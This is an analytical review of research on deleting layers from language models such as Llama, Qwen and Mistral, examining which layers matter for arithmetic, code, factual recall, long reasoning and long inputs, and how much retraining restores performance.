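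*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group, shows similar failures. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model has to work out how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. The correct answer is five. Without layer 23, Qwen finds the right reading speed, 0.4 pages per minute, but then calculates 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also chooses the right steps, but it calculates 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

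All three solutions have a sound plan but contain calculation errors. If most errors are like this, a fall in GSM8K scores is poor evidence about reasoning in the sense of working out which steps to take. The layers may matter for arithmetic rather than for reasoning or long answers as such, which would be a third possibility beyond the two that Gromov and colleagues considered. But these are only a few printed examples, and neither paper reports how many of the wrong solutions had a sound plan. One could find out by having software evaluate each expression the pruned model writes and insert the correct result. If the score recovered, that would show the model can still plan.

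### Testing arithmetic without a written solution

Shrestha and colleagues built a simpler test to isolate the arithmetic. They gave the models 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", with answers from 0 to 9, and examined only the first answer token. For each deleted layer they recorded two things:

- how much the log-probability of the correct digit changed compared with the intact model;
- how often the correct digit was the most probable one.

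The second measure separates calculation from fluency better. A deletion that makes every digit less probable by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, as with the answer letters on MMLU. The log-probability of the correct digit falls, but accuracy falls only if a wrong digit becomes more probable than the right one. The model does not have to write a chain of thought, stop at the right moment or put its answer in a particular format, so failing to do these things cannot cause an error.

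Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both measures. These were also the layers whose removal hurt its GSM8K score. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that many of the GSM8K errors come directly from damaged arithmetic. In Qwen, the arithmetic mistakes they found by reading solutions came from removing deeper layers.

Intact Llama gets only about 60% of these problems right, perhaps because it has to add 7 and 5 and subtract 6 without writing down the 12. The test is harder than GSM8K in this one respect, since the model can write down each intermediate result in a GSM8K solution. With 200 problems, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small differences between neighbouring layers could be due to chance. Deleting a layer could also lower accuracy by damaging the model's ability to read the question. A control with the same wording but no calculation,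 such as "What is the second number in (7 + 5) - 6?", would show whether the deletion damaged the arithmetic or the reading of the digits.

### A single wrong bracket

Code has its own version of the sound plan with a faulty detail. Shrestha and colleagues print a program that should count how many elements of a list must change for the list to read the same in both directions. The method is correct: the program compares each element with its mirror image and counts the mismatches. But one line closes a square bracket with a round one:

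`if arr[i] != arr[n - 1 - i):`

Python refuses to run the program at all, so it earns nothing.

Python reports why a program fails, so Shrestha and colleagues sorted the errors Qwen and Mistral made after each deletion into unbalanced parentheses, undefined variables and other invalid syntax. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the parenthesis errors. Removing certain layers from Mistral also led to malformed markers around the code block, which can stop the testing software from finding the program. The code inside the markers may still be correct, so such a failure is weak evidence that the model has lost the ability to program.

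Removing layer 23 also hurts Qwen's maths more than removing any other layer, as Nepal and colleagues found. Calling it an arithmetic layer would therefore be misleading. It may contribute to both skills separately, or it may help with something more general that both require, such as keeping exact track of earlier symbols. The error counts fit either explanation.

### Do shallow layers store knowledge while deep layers reason?

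The idea that shallow layers hold knowledge and deep layers do the reasoning has support from several kinds of research. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, base it on the similarity of models' internal representations, without removing any layers. Gromov and colleagues leaned towards a similar view after pruning Llama-2-70B. Song and colleagues conclude from single-layer removal that knowledge and retrieval sit mainly in shallow layers, while reasoning accuracy relies heavily on deeper ones. Their main results by task are these:

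| Test | Scoring | Model | Layers whose removal hurts | Largest drop reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | likelihood | Llama-3.1-8B | the earliest | 30 points |
| MathQA | likelihood | Llama-3.1-8B | early, with smaller drops into the middle | 6 points |
| GSM8K, 1 or 4 examples in the prompt | generation | Qwen3-8B | 6, 23 and 35 in particular | over 50 points |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | generation | Llama-3.1-8B | shallow and middle | 60 points or more |

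(Song and colleagues also give a second, cross-entropy-based accuracy for the first two tests, with drops of up to 50 and 8 points.)

The results on HellaSwag and GSM8K show the expected contrast, but the two benchmarks differ in scoring method as well as subject matter. In Song and colleagues' own MMLU experiment, changing only the scoring method made middle and deep layers look important, so the difference in scoring could also explain some or all of the contrast between HellaSwag and GSM8K.

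MathQA might have settled this, because it consists of maths problems but uses likelihood scoring. Removing middle layers lowered the score only slightly, but the test was probably too insensitive to show a larger effect. Deleting an early layer lowered HellaSwag scores by up to 30 points but MathQA scores by at most 6, which suggests that the intact model's MathQA score was already close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

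The labels given to tests are also open to dispute. Song and colleagues treat HellaSwag as a test of commonsense knowledge. Scores stayed stable when they deleted single deep layers, which they take as evidence that such knowledge depends on shallow layers. Gromov and colleagues deleted whole blocks of deep layers and took the drop in HellaSwag scores as evidence that those layers are used for reasoning. The results are compatible because the deletions differed, but HellaSwag cannot support a division between knowledge and reasoning if one team counts it as a test of knowledge and the other as a test of reasoning.

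Another of Song and colleagues' experiments is awkward for the claim that knowledge is shallow. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA science questions with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. The evidence made the model more robust to deletions, with the largest benefit in the middle and deeper layers. If those layers did nothing for knowledge, providing the facts should not have made their removal less harmful. (The evidence may also have made the questions easier in general, leaving the right answer with a larger lead.)

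### Factual questions with written answers

A fairer comparison needs factual questions that the model answers in writing, and Nepal and colleagues ran one. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B by setting all the layer's weights to zero, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. They tested maths with 1,000 GSM8K problems and 500 harder ones from MATH500, and factual recall with 1,000 TriviaQA questions without supporting text.

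In maths, the most damaging deletions lowered accuracy by 60–80%. The critical layers were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. On TriviaQA, the most damaging deletion typically lowered accuracy by only 10–30%, and no layer stood out. Both tests required written answers, so the scoring method alone cannot explain the difference.

Combining these findings with those of the other two teams gives a rough picture for Llama-3.1-8B:

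| | Software supplies the candidates | Model writes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | MMLU: mainly the earliest layers matter (Song and colleagues) | TriviaQA: moderate drops, no layer stands out (Nepal and colleagues) |
| **Calculation** | One-digit sums: substantial drops near the middle (Shrestha and colleagues) | GSM8K: very large drops at layers 15 and 18 (Nepal and colleagues) |

In both columns, removing a middle layer harms calculation more than it harms performance on factual questions. The left column is more informative because MMLU and the one-digit sums both depend on ranking a few candidates for a single token. It is good evidence that removing some middle layers damages calculation in particular, although the comparison spans separate studies that did not all use the same version of Llama.

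The tests in the right column are less well matched than they look. The TriviaQA scorer accepts any response that contains the correct answer, even if the rest is rambling. A maths answer must end in the right number, which may depend on several earlier results. The chance of reaching that number is then the product of the chances of getting each step right, as with the critical tokens in a long answer.

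Suppose that deleting a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 70% on every kind of question. Accuracy then falls from 98% to 70% on one-step questions, a relative loss of 29%, and from 92% to 24% on four-step questions, a relative loss of 74%. These losses lie within the ranges that Nepal and colleagues report for facts and maths respectively, even though the damage to each step is the same.

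So the larger drop in maths does not by itself show that maths has specialised layers and factual recall has none. A fair test would compare questions with the same number of steps, or look for small dips on TriviaQA at layers 15 and 18. Nepal and colleagues mention only small fluctuations there. They originally wrote that factual recall has no critical layers, but in the NeurIPS abstract of *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, they write only that it shows "relatively smaller drops".

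### The same layers before and after post-training

Nepal and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when developers train a finished base model further to improve its maths. For each of the two model families, they compared four versions:

- the base model;
- a version trained to follow instructions;
- a distilled version, trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model;
- a version trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

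The critical layers were nearly the same in all four. They also stayed the same across five difficulty levels and the subject categories of MATH500. Nepal and colleagues conclude that these layers become important during the original training, and that later training refines the model without reorganising it. The evidence covers two families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Song and colleagues instead argue that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model started from a higher GSM8K score and was slightly more robust to the removal of deeper layers, but removing early and middle layers still did severe damage. But their results fit Nepal and colleagues' conclusion quite well, since distillation seems to have made some of the drops in score smaller without changing which layers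 were most sensitive.

Song and colleagues also swapped attention output matrices between the two models. Each attention layer applies this matrix just before adding its result to the residual stream. When they replaced the matrix in one layer of the distilled model with the base model's version, GSM8K accuracy fell by up to 6 points. The losses came from replacements in the early and middle layers, while accuracy was comparatively stable for later ones. If distillation had mainly improved reasoning in the deep layers, swapping their matrices should have lowered accuracy the most. They did not swap the MLP layers, so this test would have missed any change there.

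Song and colleagues got weaker results when they searched the distilled model for "reasoning heads". An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Removing single heads lowered accuracy by about 3 points in layer 12, 1.5 points in layer 18 and 0.8 points in layer 30. On the full GSM8K test of 1,319 problems, 0.8 points is about 11 problems. Song and colleagues tested every head in layer 30 and reported the one whose removal lowered accuracy most, so a loss of that size could easily be chance. Removing some heads in layer 18 even improved the score slightly.

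To find out what makes the critical layers special, Nepal and colleagues sorted the token vectors of a long maths text into clusters at each layer and compared them with the clusters at the first layer. Their measure, normalised mutual information, is 1 if two groupings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The score fell sharply around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, close to the critical layers. On a text of trivia questions it hardly changed. They suggest that the first layer groups similar tokens, such as numbers with numbers, and that the critical layers mix these groups to relate different types of token. They call this analysis exploratory. It used only one text for each subject, and the trivia text had less varied tokens at the start.

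### The sensitive layers are not always deep

If deep layers did the reasoning, the most damaging deletions on maths problems should cluster near the end of the network. Leaving aside the first few layers, whose removal often makes a model incoherent, the studies point to these:

| Model | Number of layers | Most damaging layers for maths | Position, counted from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 and 18 | 50% and 59% |
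| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 23 | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 6, 23 and 35 | 19%, 67% and 100% |

Only Qwen-2.5 fits well with Song and colleagues' general conclusion that reasoning relies on deep layers. In Llama, the sensitive layers lie near the middle, and the researchers themselves describe its deeper layers as mainly stabilising the result.

Removing certain layers near either end of Qwen3-8B damages the model. Layer 35 is its last, and removing the last layer of Llama-2-7B hurt that model even on ordinary text, so a last layer can matter for much more than maths. Song and colleagues found that removing any one of certain heads in layer 35 lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, and they call these reasoning heads. But they tested these heads only on GSM8K. If removing one also left the model unable to write a summary, "writing head" would be a more accurate name.

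Other work places reasoning in the middle layers. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) assigns factual knowledge to shallow layers, as Song and colleagues do, but multi-step reasoning to intermediate ones. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the strongest signs of combining information in the middle layers of Qwen3, while the outer layers mostly preserve and route it. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing all the attention components from the middle third of a model called Falcon-H1 lowered its GSM8K score from 40% to zero. But Falcon-H1 also contains state-space components, a different mechanism for carrying information along the text. Removing those from the first third lowered the GSM8K score to 2% and the MMLU score from 56.8% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. Because both scores collapsed,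 this result can't show which ability depended on the removed components.

Models also differ in which layers matter least when the test is plain text. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that removing any one of 21 of the 31 tested layers in Llama-2-7B raises perplexity by less than 0.5. Removing layer 12, in the middle, did the least harm. In Mistral, the least harmful removals were in the deep layers, 23 to 27. A rule about depth learned from one model may therefore identify the wrong layers in another, even when the test doesn't measure reasoning.

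### Why a damaging deletion does not locate an ability

A model might multiply in three stages. Layer 10 copies the two numbers to the position where the model generates its answer, layer 15 multiplies them, and layer 20 turns the product into a high probability for the right digit. Deleting any of these layers would make the answer wrong, so a plot of accuracy by deleted layer would show three similar drops and wouldn't reveal which layer did the multiplication. Each drop shows at most that the answer depended on that layer, directly or indirectly.

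The calculation may even happen in a layer that the plot does not single out. If layer 20 does the multiplication, deleting layer 15 can make the multiplication fail by giving layer 20 unfamiliar input, and the drop will appear at layer 15. Setting a layer's weights to zero, as Nepal and colleagues do, has the same problem, because later layers still lose that layer's usual contribution.

A small drop is just as ambiguous. If layers 16 and 17 can each do the same calculation, deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, even though the intact model uses both. Overlap between neighbouring layers would also explain why Su and colleagues usually found extra damage when they removed nearby groups together. TriviaQA could therefore lack a critical layer because many layers share the work of recalling facts.

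*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) illustrates how an ability can depend on a group of layers, using plus and minus signs in mathematical answers. It identifies a set of late MLP layers in each of five models and measures how much removing them reduces the lead, in logits, of the sign the model writes. Removing one attention head never reduced the lead by more than 0.46. Removing one MLP layer reduced it by at most 0.63, except in Llama, where removing a single layer reduced it by as much as 3.46. Removing the whole set reduced it by 0.9 to 7.1 in three of the five models, more than removing any of 40 comparable sets of five randomly chosen layers did. This suggests that the reduction did not come simply from losing five layers. The paper concludes that the identified layers are necessary for the effect but not sufficient to produce it.

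Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, are similarly cautious about the division by depth. They cite Song and colleagues among the evidence for partial specialisation, but use the division only as a hypothesis about how a model's internal activity might differ between tasks and make no causal claims. They also place tasks on a continuum between recalling facts and transforming them, since most tasks involve both. GSM8K, for example, requires a model to know what a dozen is, choose the right operations and carry them out, and a wrong final number does not show which of these failed.

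## What happens when the reasoning or the input is long?

A GSM8K solution usually takes a few sentences. Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, can write thousands of tokens on one competition problem. Their accuracy tends to rise when they can write more, an effect called test-time scaling. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, measured how layer pruning affects test-time scaling.

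Long inputs pose a separate problem because a model may have to read a whole document to write one word. Few researchers have tested pruned models on long inputs, so there is little evidence for conclusions about how these models handle them.

### Longer thinking and more attempts

Wang and colleagues studied two ways of using more computation on a problem. In one, sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of thought, which gives it room to check its work or try another approach. They tested budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens and averaged the results of three runs.

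In parallel scaling, the model writes several independent solutions. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k solutions is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves once in 20 attempts has a pass@32 of 81%, while one that it never solves stays at zero however many solutions it writes. The average therefore levels off at roughly the share of problems that the model can still solve at all.

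The experiment used Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and s1.1-7B, a 28-layer model made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with long worked solutions. There were three tests:

- MATH500;
- GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each;
- AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American competition.

Another language model graded the answers so that an unusual format would not count as a mistake. Each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points.

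Wang and colleagues removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and one or two from s1.1-7B. They chose the layers by Block Influence, in reverse order (sparing the last layer), or with LaCo, a method that merges neighbouring layers. If θ(l) stands for the weights of layer l, merging the next m layers into it gives

θ*(l) = θ(l) + Σ [θ(l+k) − θ(l)], summed over k = 1 to m

With m = 1, the right-hand side is just θ(l+1), so merging two layers amounts to deleting the earlier one.

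The three layers of Qwen3-8B with the lowest Block Influence scores were 20, 17 and 21 when the calibration text came from books, but 2, 3 and 1 when it came from MATH500 problems. Llama-3.1-8B's ranking barely changed. Calibrating on maths can therefore lead to the deletion of early layers in some reasoning models, and many other experiments found early layers to be among the most damaging to remove. The main experiments used the selection based on books.

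### One, two and three layers

With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still improved when given more thinking tokens. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond was close to or slightly above the intact model's, although a small lead on 198 questions could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues report that this scaling collapsed when they removed two or three layers. s1.1-7B was more fragile. Removing one layer substantially weakened its scaling, and with two removed, its accuracy stayed flat or fell as the token budget grew. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions did not restore either model's scaling.

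In a separate comparison, they report that Qwen3-8B's AIME24 accuracy collapsed after deleting one layer chosen by Block Influence and was near zero with 10% of the layers gone, while MMLU declined gradually. This conflicts somewhat with the model's resilience in the main experiment, perhaps because the comparison used the test software's default settings.

The main scaling results are plotted as curves without numbers, but the experiments with sampling settings include numerical results for the pruned Qwen3-8B on AIME24, averaged over the three pruning methods.

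| Thinking tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer removed | 35.2% | 31.9% | 35.9% | 37.4% | 44.8% |
| Two layers removed | 7.8% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 12.2% | 14.8% |

At the largest budget, removing the second layer lowers the score by 30 points, or nine problems out of 30, which is far more than chance would explain. Smaller differences are less reliable because scores for the same setting vary across three sets of runs. With one layer removed and 8,192 tokens, the scores are 44.8%, 47.8% and 43.3%. With two layers removed and 1,024 tokens, they are 10.7%, 16.7% and 20.0%.

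"Collapse" is also a questionable description of what happens to scaling in these figures. Between the smallest and largest budgets, the models missing one layer gained 9.6 points and those missing two gained 7.0, a difference of less than one problem. The gap between them was already 27 points at 512 tokens. Removing the second layer seems mainly to have lowered scores at every budget, so much of the damage was present before the model did any long reasoning. However, these are averages, so scores for one of the pruning methods could have not improved with a larger budget, and the intact model may gain more from a large budget than either pruned group.

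Surprisingly, a pruned 8B model can solve a third of these problems with only 512 thinking tokens. The budget may limit only the thinking section and let the model keep reasoning in its final answer. If so, the smallest budget is not a very strict test of short reasoning.

Parallel scaling helped the pruned Qwen3-8B models somewhat, but those missing two or more layers still scored far below the intact model on AIME24, even with 32 attempts per problem. Some solutions had apparently become so improbable that 32 attempts rarely produced them. By contrast, ten attempts nearly closed the gap on the short reading questions in *The Benchmark Illusion*. But the two experiments used different kinds of pruning, so task length and difficulty may not be the only reasons for the difference.

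### Do loops explain the failures?

One AIME24 problem asks for the smallest prime p whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some n, and then the smallest m for which p² divides m⁴ + 1. With one layer removed, s1.1-7B correctly identified 17 as the prime. It then wrote that 17 divides 83521 − 17, which is true, and repeated this until it reached its length limit, without getting to the answer, 110. On a MATH500 problem, the same kind of model kept rechecking cases it had already ruled out, in slightly different words each time.

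Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens occurred in it at least ten times. They also used Self-BLEU, here the average similarity of each sentence to all the others, to detect low diversity.

| Model | Pruning method | Looping responses, 1 → 2 layers removed | Self-BLEU, 1 → 2 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | none | 30% | 0.685 |
| s1.1-7B | Block Influence | 83% → 87% | 0.894 → 0.871 |
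| s1.1-7B | reverse order | 97% → 63% | 0.521 → 0.442 |
| s1.1-7B | LaCo | 77% → 100% | 0.812 → 0.936 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 10% | 0.688 |
| Qwen3-8B | Block Influence | 40% → 100% | 0.805 → 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B | reverse order | 53% → 87% | 0.601 → 0.606 |
| Qwen3-8B | LaCo | 3% → 10% | 0.586 → 0.674 |

Looping could explain part of the flat scaling curve, since a model stuck in a loop gains nothing from 4,000 more tokens. Loops became much more common in 10 of the 12 pruned models, but the two Qwen3-8B models pruned with LaCo looped no more often than the intact model. Since Wang and colleagues describe a collapse with two layers removed whichever method they used, loops cannot be the whole cause.

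Loop rates can also differ sharply between very similar deletions. On Qwen3-8B, reverse-order pruning started by deleting layer 34. LaCo started by absorbing layer 34, which in effect deleted layer 33 if the software follows the published formula. One of the resulting models looped in 3% of its responses and the other in 53%.

The diversity result is weaker than the paper suggests. Only six of the 12 pruned models have higher Self-BLEU scores than the intact ones, although the paper states that pruned models score higher. All four models pruned in reverse order score lower, which would mean that their text is more varied. But a low score doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because unrelated nonsense sentences would also have little in common.

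Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini count how often s1.1-7B checked a result, backtracked, or divided the problem into subgoals in its AIME24 solutions. The intact model checked a result 2.2 times per solution. With one layer removed, the count was between 0.4 and 0.9, depending on the pruning method, and with two removed, it was between 0 and 0.9. Backtracking and subgoals also became rarer in every pruned model.

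The counts exclude repetitive text, which complicates the comparison. Most of these models' responses contained loops, so much less text may have remained in which a check could appear. A count per thousand remaining tokens would show whether the models check their work less often. Checking and backtracking also do not ensure correct answers. Full fine-tuning restored both to roughly their original frequency and nearly eliminated the verbatim loops, but accuracy on long problems did not recover.

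### Changing the sampling does not help

If a model repeats itself, an obvious remedy is to change how it picks the next token. Wang and colleagues tried different temperatures and two kinds of penalty for reusing tokens. A repetition penalty r lowers the logit of any token that has already appeared, typically by dividing it by r if it is positive. A frequency penalty λ grows with each use:

new logit = old logit − λ · (number of earlier uses)

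The table shows some of the results for the pruned Qwen3-8B on AIME24 with 8,192 thinking tokens, again averaged over the pruning methods.

| Setting | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 (greedy decoding) | 36.3% | 8.5% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 48.2% | 12.2% |
| Temperature 1.0, the default | 44.8% | 14.8% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 22.6% | 1.5% |
| Repetition penalty 1.1 | 46.7% | 11.1% |
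| Repetition penalty 1.5 | 12.2% | 0% |
| Frequency penalty 0.1 | 15.6% | 4.4% |

No decoding setting brought the performance of models missing two layers close to that of models missing one. Moderate temperatures worked better than greedy decoding, but the difference between 0.7 and 1.0 was within the variation between repeated runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that pruning causes a deeper deficit than sampling can correct.

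The penalties are a poor test of that conclusion, because they make it hard for any model to write mathematics. A long solution may need the digit 1 or an equals sign hundreds of times. After 100 uses, a frequency penalty of 0.1 lowers the token's logit by 10, which divides its odds by about 22,000. The experiment tested only pruned models, so it does not show how much the same penalties would harm the intact model.

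### Almost every layer seems to matter on AIME24

Wang and colleagues also removed each layer of both models in turn and repeated the sequential test on AIME24. They found that nearly all layers contribute and removing just one often causes a substantial loss. Shrestha and colleagues, by contrast, found several layers they could remove with minimal effect on GSM8K, HumanEval+ and XSUM.

The difference may come more from the tests than from the layers. Errors can build up over a long solution, so a layer with a small general role can look essential. There are also few problems, so for a score near 45%, sampling alone gives the average of three runs a standard error of up to five points. With 28 or 36 layers to compare, some apparent losses of two or three problems would arise by chance. The overall pattern is credible, but the ranking of individual layers is much less so.

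Wang and colleagues infer that reasoning depends on contributions from across the network, but Nepal and colleagues found that a few layers were critical for shorter maths problems. Both could be true if a few layers are crucial for calculation and most of the others make each step slightly more reliable.

### Finding one item in a long list

Key-value retrieval is a simple test of whether a model can find something in its input. The prompt lists pairs of keys and values, and the model has to match one key with its value. Song and colleagues ran this test while removing one layer at a time.

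In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while accuracy stayed nearly perfect when any later layer was removed. In the older LLaMA-1 7B, removing one of the first two layers lowered accuracy by up to 60 points, and removing layer 8 or layer 10 also lowered it. Removing a single attention head in layer 8 lowered accuracy by up to 5 points, with smaller effects in layer 10.

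The difference between these two models more likely comes from training than from size, because Meta trained Llama-3.1 on far more text and much longer inputs. Song and colleagues suggest that retrieval is less concentrated in a few layers in smaller models, but these two are nearly the same size and both have 32 layers.

The retrieval test used likelihood scoring, so the models never had to write out a value, and the paper does not state how long the inputs were. Because accuracy was close to perfect, the test could not register moderate damage. The results show that Llama-3.1-8B can do this particular task with any single later layer removed. They do not establish that its early layers perform the retrieval, because deleting the earliest layers harms almost every ability. They also do not show that the model could still search a long document after losing several layers at once.

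### Attention layers and longer prompts

The study in which He and colleagues introduced separate rankings for attention and MLP layers also includes one of the few direct tests on longer prompts. They removed layers from a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, with no healing. The task, BANKING77, is to assign a bank customer's message to one of 77 categories. The prompts contained one to five solved examples per category, which made them 2,000 to 14,000 tokens long.

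| Tokens in the prompt | 2,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 14,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 26 | 70 | 75 | 76 | 81 | 65.6 |
| Without 4 attention layers | 28 | 63 | 68 | 75 | 73 | 61.4 |
| Without 8 attention layers | 15 | 50 | 53 | 58 | 64 | 48.0 |
| Without 4 MLP layers | 21 | 57 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 54.6 |
| Without 8 MLP layers | 11 | 42 | 43 | 48 | 51 | 39.0 |

He et al. write that removing attention layers maintains performance. On the study's short tests, removing eight of 32 attention layers lowered Mistral-7B's average only from 70.3% to 69.8% and Llama-3-8B's from 67.6% to 67.4%. On its longer tests, removing eight lowered the average by 17.6 points. Attention layers that look dispensable on short tests can therefore still matter a good deal on longer ones, although the two sets of tests also used different models.

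The table gives little evidence that prompt length caused the drop in score. Without eight attention layers, the model kept 58% of its score on the shortest prompts and 79% on the longest. The longer prompts also contained more examples, which may have made up for some of the damage. The large number of categories could matter more than length, since the model has to choose among 77 labels. Each score comes from only 100 messages, so its standard error can reach 5 points. To isolate the effect of length, one could keep the examples fixed and pad the prompt with irrelevant text.

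### Compressed models with further training

Training after compression can preserve long-context performance, at least when it includes long texts. *Puzzle* (2024) describes a method that removes some attention and MLP layers, shrinks some, and replaces some with a simple linear map. A linear map doesn't move information between positions as an attention layer does, so in that respect replacing the attention layer is like deleting it.

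The researchers used it to reduce Llama-3.3-70B to 49 billion parameters. The further training included 5 billion tokens with inputs of 64,000 tokens and another 5 billion with inputs of 128,000. They tested the compressed model on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding planted facts ("needles") in a long text. It scored 97.4% at 4,000 tokens, against 96.8% for the original, and 87.4% at 64,000, against 88.9%. Both scores fell much further at 128,000 tokens, to 49.6% for the compressed model and 52.3% for the original.

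A similar model, compressed from Llama-3.1-70B and trained on inputs of at most 8,000 tokens, kept over 96% of the original's accuracy at 16,000 tokens but deteriorated beyond 64,000. Healing on short texts may therefore leave damage that appears only on long inputs. The method combines deletion with replacement and shrinking, so neither result shows how many attention layers a model can lose outright.

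Some of the damage to a model's handling of long documents is visible in its output. *DepthKV* (2026) kept every layer but discarded part of one layer's key-value cache at a time, so that the layer retained less of the document. For certain layers, this made the model's summaries shorter or incomplete and lowered their scores on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap. A summary that stops early will usually score worse on ROUGE-1 even if everything in it is correct.

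The choice of task also matters within a single long-context test. *DASH* (2026) replaced some of the attention in Qwen2.5-3B with more efficient mechanisms, trained the result on 600 million tokens, and ran RULER with inputs of 4,096 tokens. One version averaged 73.0% across the 13 tasks, compared with 91.1% for the original model. It still scored 100% on the first single-needle task, so a simple retrieval test like that one would have shown no damage.

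## How much does healing restore?

Healing runs differ in size by a factor of several thousand. Lu and colleagues healed their pruned models on a dataset of 12.7 million tokens, while Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a model with half its layers removed, was healed on about 94 billion. The runs also differ in which weights the training can change and who wrote the training text. These differences and the choice of layers to delete all affect how much healing restores.

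### Training a few layers instead of adding LoRA weights

Lu and colleagues removed eight of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained the model for two passes over Alpaca-cleaned, a set of about 50,000 instructions with answers. They varied which weights could change. LoRA and QLoRA added 16 million trainable weights across the remaining layers. Partial-layer fine-tuning instead trained some of the original weights: the output matrix, which turns the final vector into token scores, and up to the last three remaining layers. With three layers, it trained 1,180 million weights, 75 times as many as LoRA or QLoRA.

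Partial-layer fine-tuning was the fastest, taking 2.2 hours compared with 2.9 for LoRA and 4.8 for QLoRA. Training computes gradients backwards from the output, so in partial-layer fine-tuning it can stop when it reaches the frozen layers. But QLoRA needed less than a third as much memory as either of the others.

Lu and colleagues chose the layers to delete in several ways, including reverse order and the Taylor score. The Taylor score estimates how much the model's loss L would change if a weight w became zero, and adds up the estimates for all the weights in a layer:

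score = Σ |w · ∂L/∂w|

The layers with the lowest scores are deleted first.

| Layers removed | Healing | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 67.9% | 59.1% | 74.0% | 63.0% |
| 8, reverse order | QLoRA | 60.3% | 39.8% | 62.7% | 51.7% |
| 8, reverse order | LoRA | 63.4% | 40.1% | 62.4% | 52.7% |
| 8, reverse order | output matrix and last three layers | 65.7% | 53.2% | 66.5% | 58.1% |
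| 8, Taylor | LoRA | 28.6% | 49.6% | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| 8, Taylor | output matrix and last three layers | 62.8% | 52.9% | 71.5% | 57.0% |

After Taylor pruning, switching from LoRA to partial-layer fine-tuning raised the MMLU score from just above chance to 62.8%. After reverse-order pruning, the same switch added only 2.3 points. The two fine-tuning methods did equally well on WinoGrande after Taylor pruning, so testing on WinoGrande alone would give no reason to prefer either.

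The LoRA-healed Taylor model also scored 25.0% on CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, but 68.5% on the science questions of ARC-Easy. Test software normally scores MMLU and CMMLU by the letter of the answer, and the other six tests by the text of the candidate answers. The model may therefore have lost the ability to match letters to options while keeping most of its knowledge. A small set of general instructions is unlikely to have retaught it law, medicine and the other MMLU subjects.

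Fine-tuning can raise scores even in an undamaged model. But when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the intact Llama, its average rose only from 63.0% to 63.4% with partial-layer fine-tuning and to 63.5% with LoRA. The large differences between the healed models therefore come from how well each method repairs damage. The main tables give the healed models' final scores but not their scores before healing, so they don't show how much each model regained.

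Lu and colleagues' ICLR 2026 version recommends removing the final layers and then training the output matrix and the last three remaining layers. It reports gains of 4% to 10% over other pruning methods on Llama-3-70B, so the approach also seems to work on a much larger model. However, all eight original tests use likelihood scoring, so they do not test whether the healed models could solve a maths problem in writing.

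This amount of training also has limits. With 16 of its 32 layers removed in reverse order, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.0% on MMLU after LoRA healing, the same as guessing. Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama-2, still scored 43.7%, compared with 48.6% when intact. Gromov and colleagues found the same unusual tolerance of pruning in Llama-2 itself. But on HellaSwag, another multiple-choice test, Vicuna's score fell from 56.4% to 29.2% even after healing, which is close to guessing.

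### Is low-rank training the obstacle?

Shrestha and colleagues reached a different conclusion about LoRA-style training. They removed seven layers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and healed the pruned model in two ways, once with QLoRA and once by training all its weights. The two healed models had comparable GSM8K accuracy, so the team used QLoRA for most of their other experiments.

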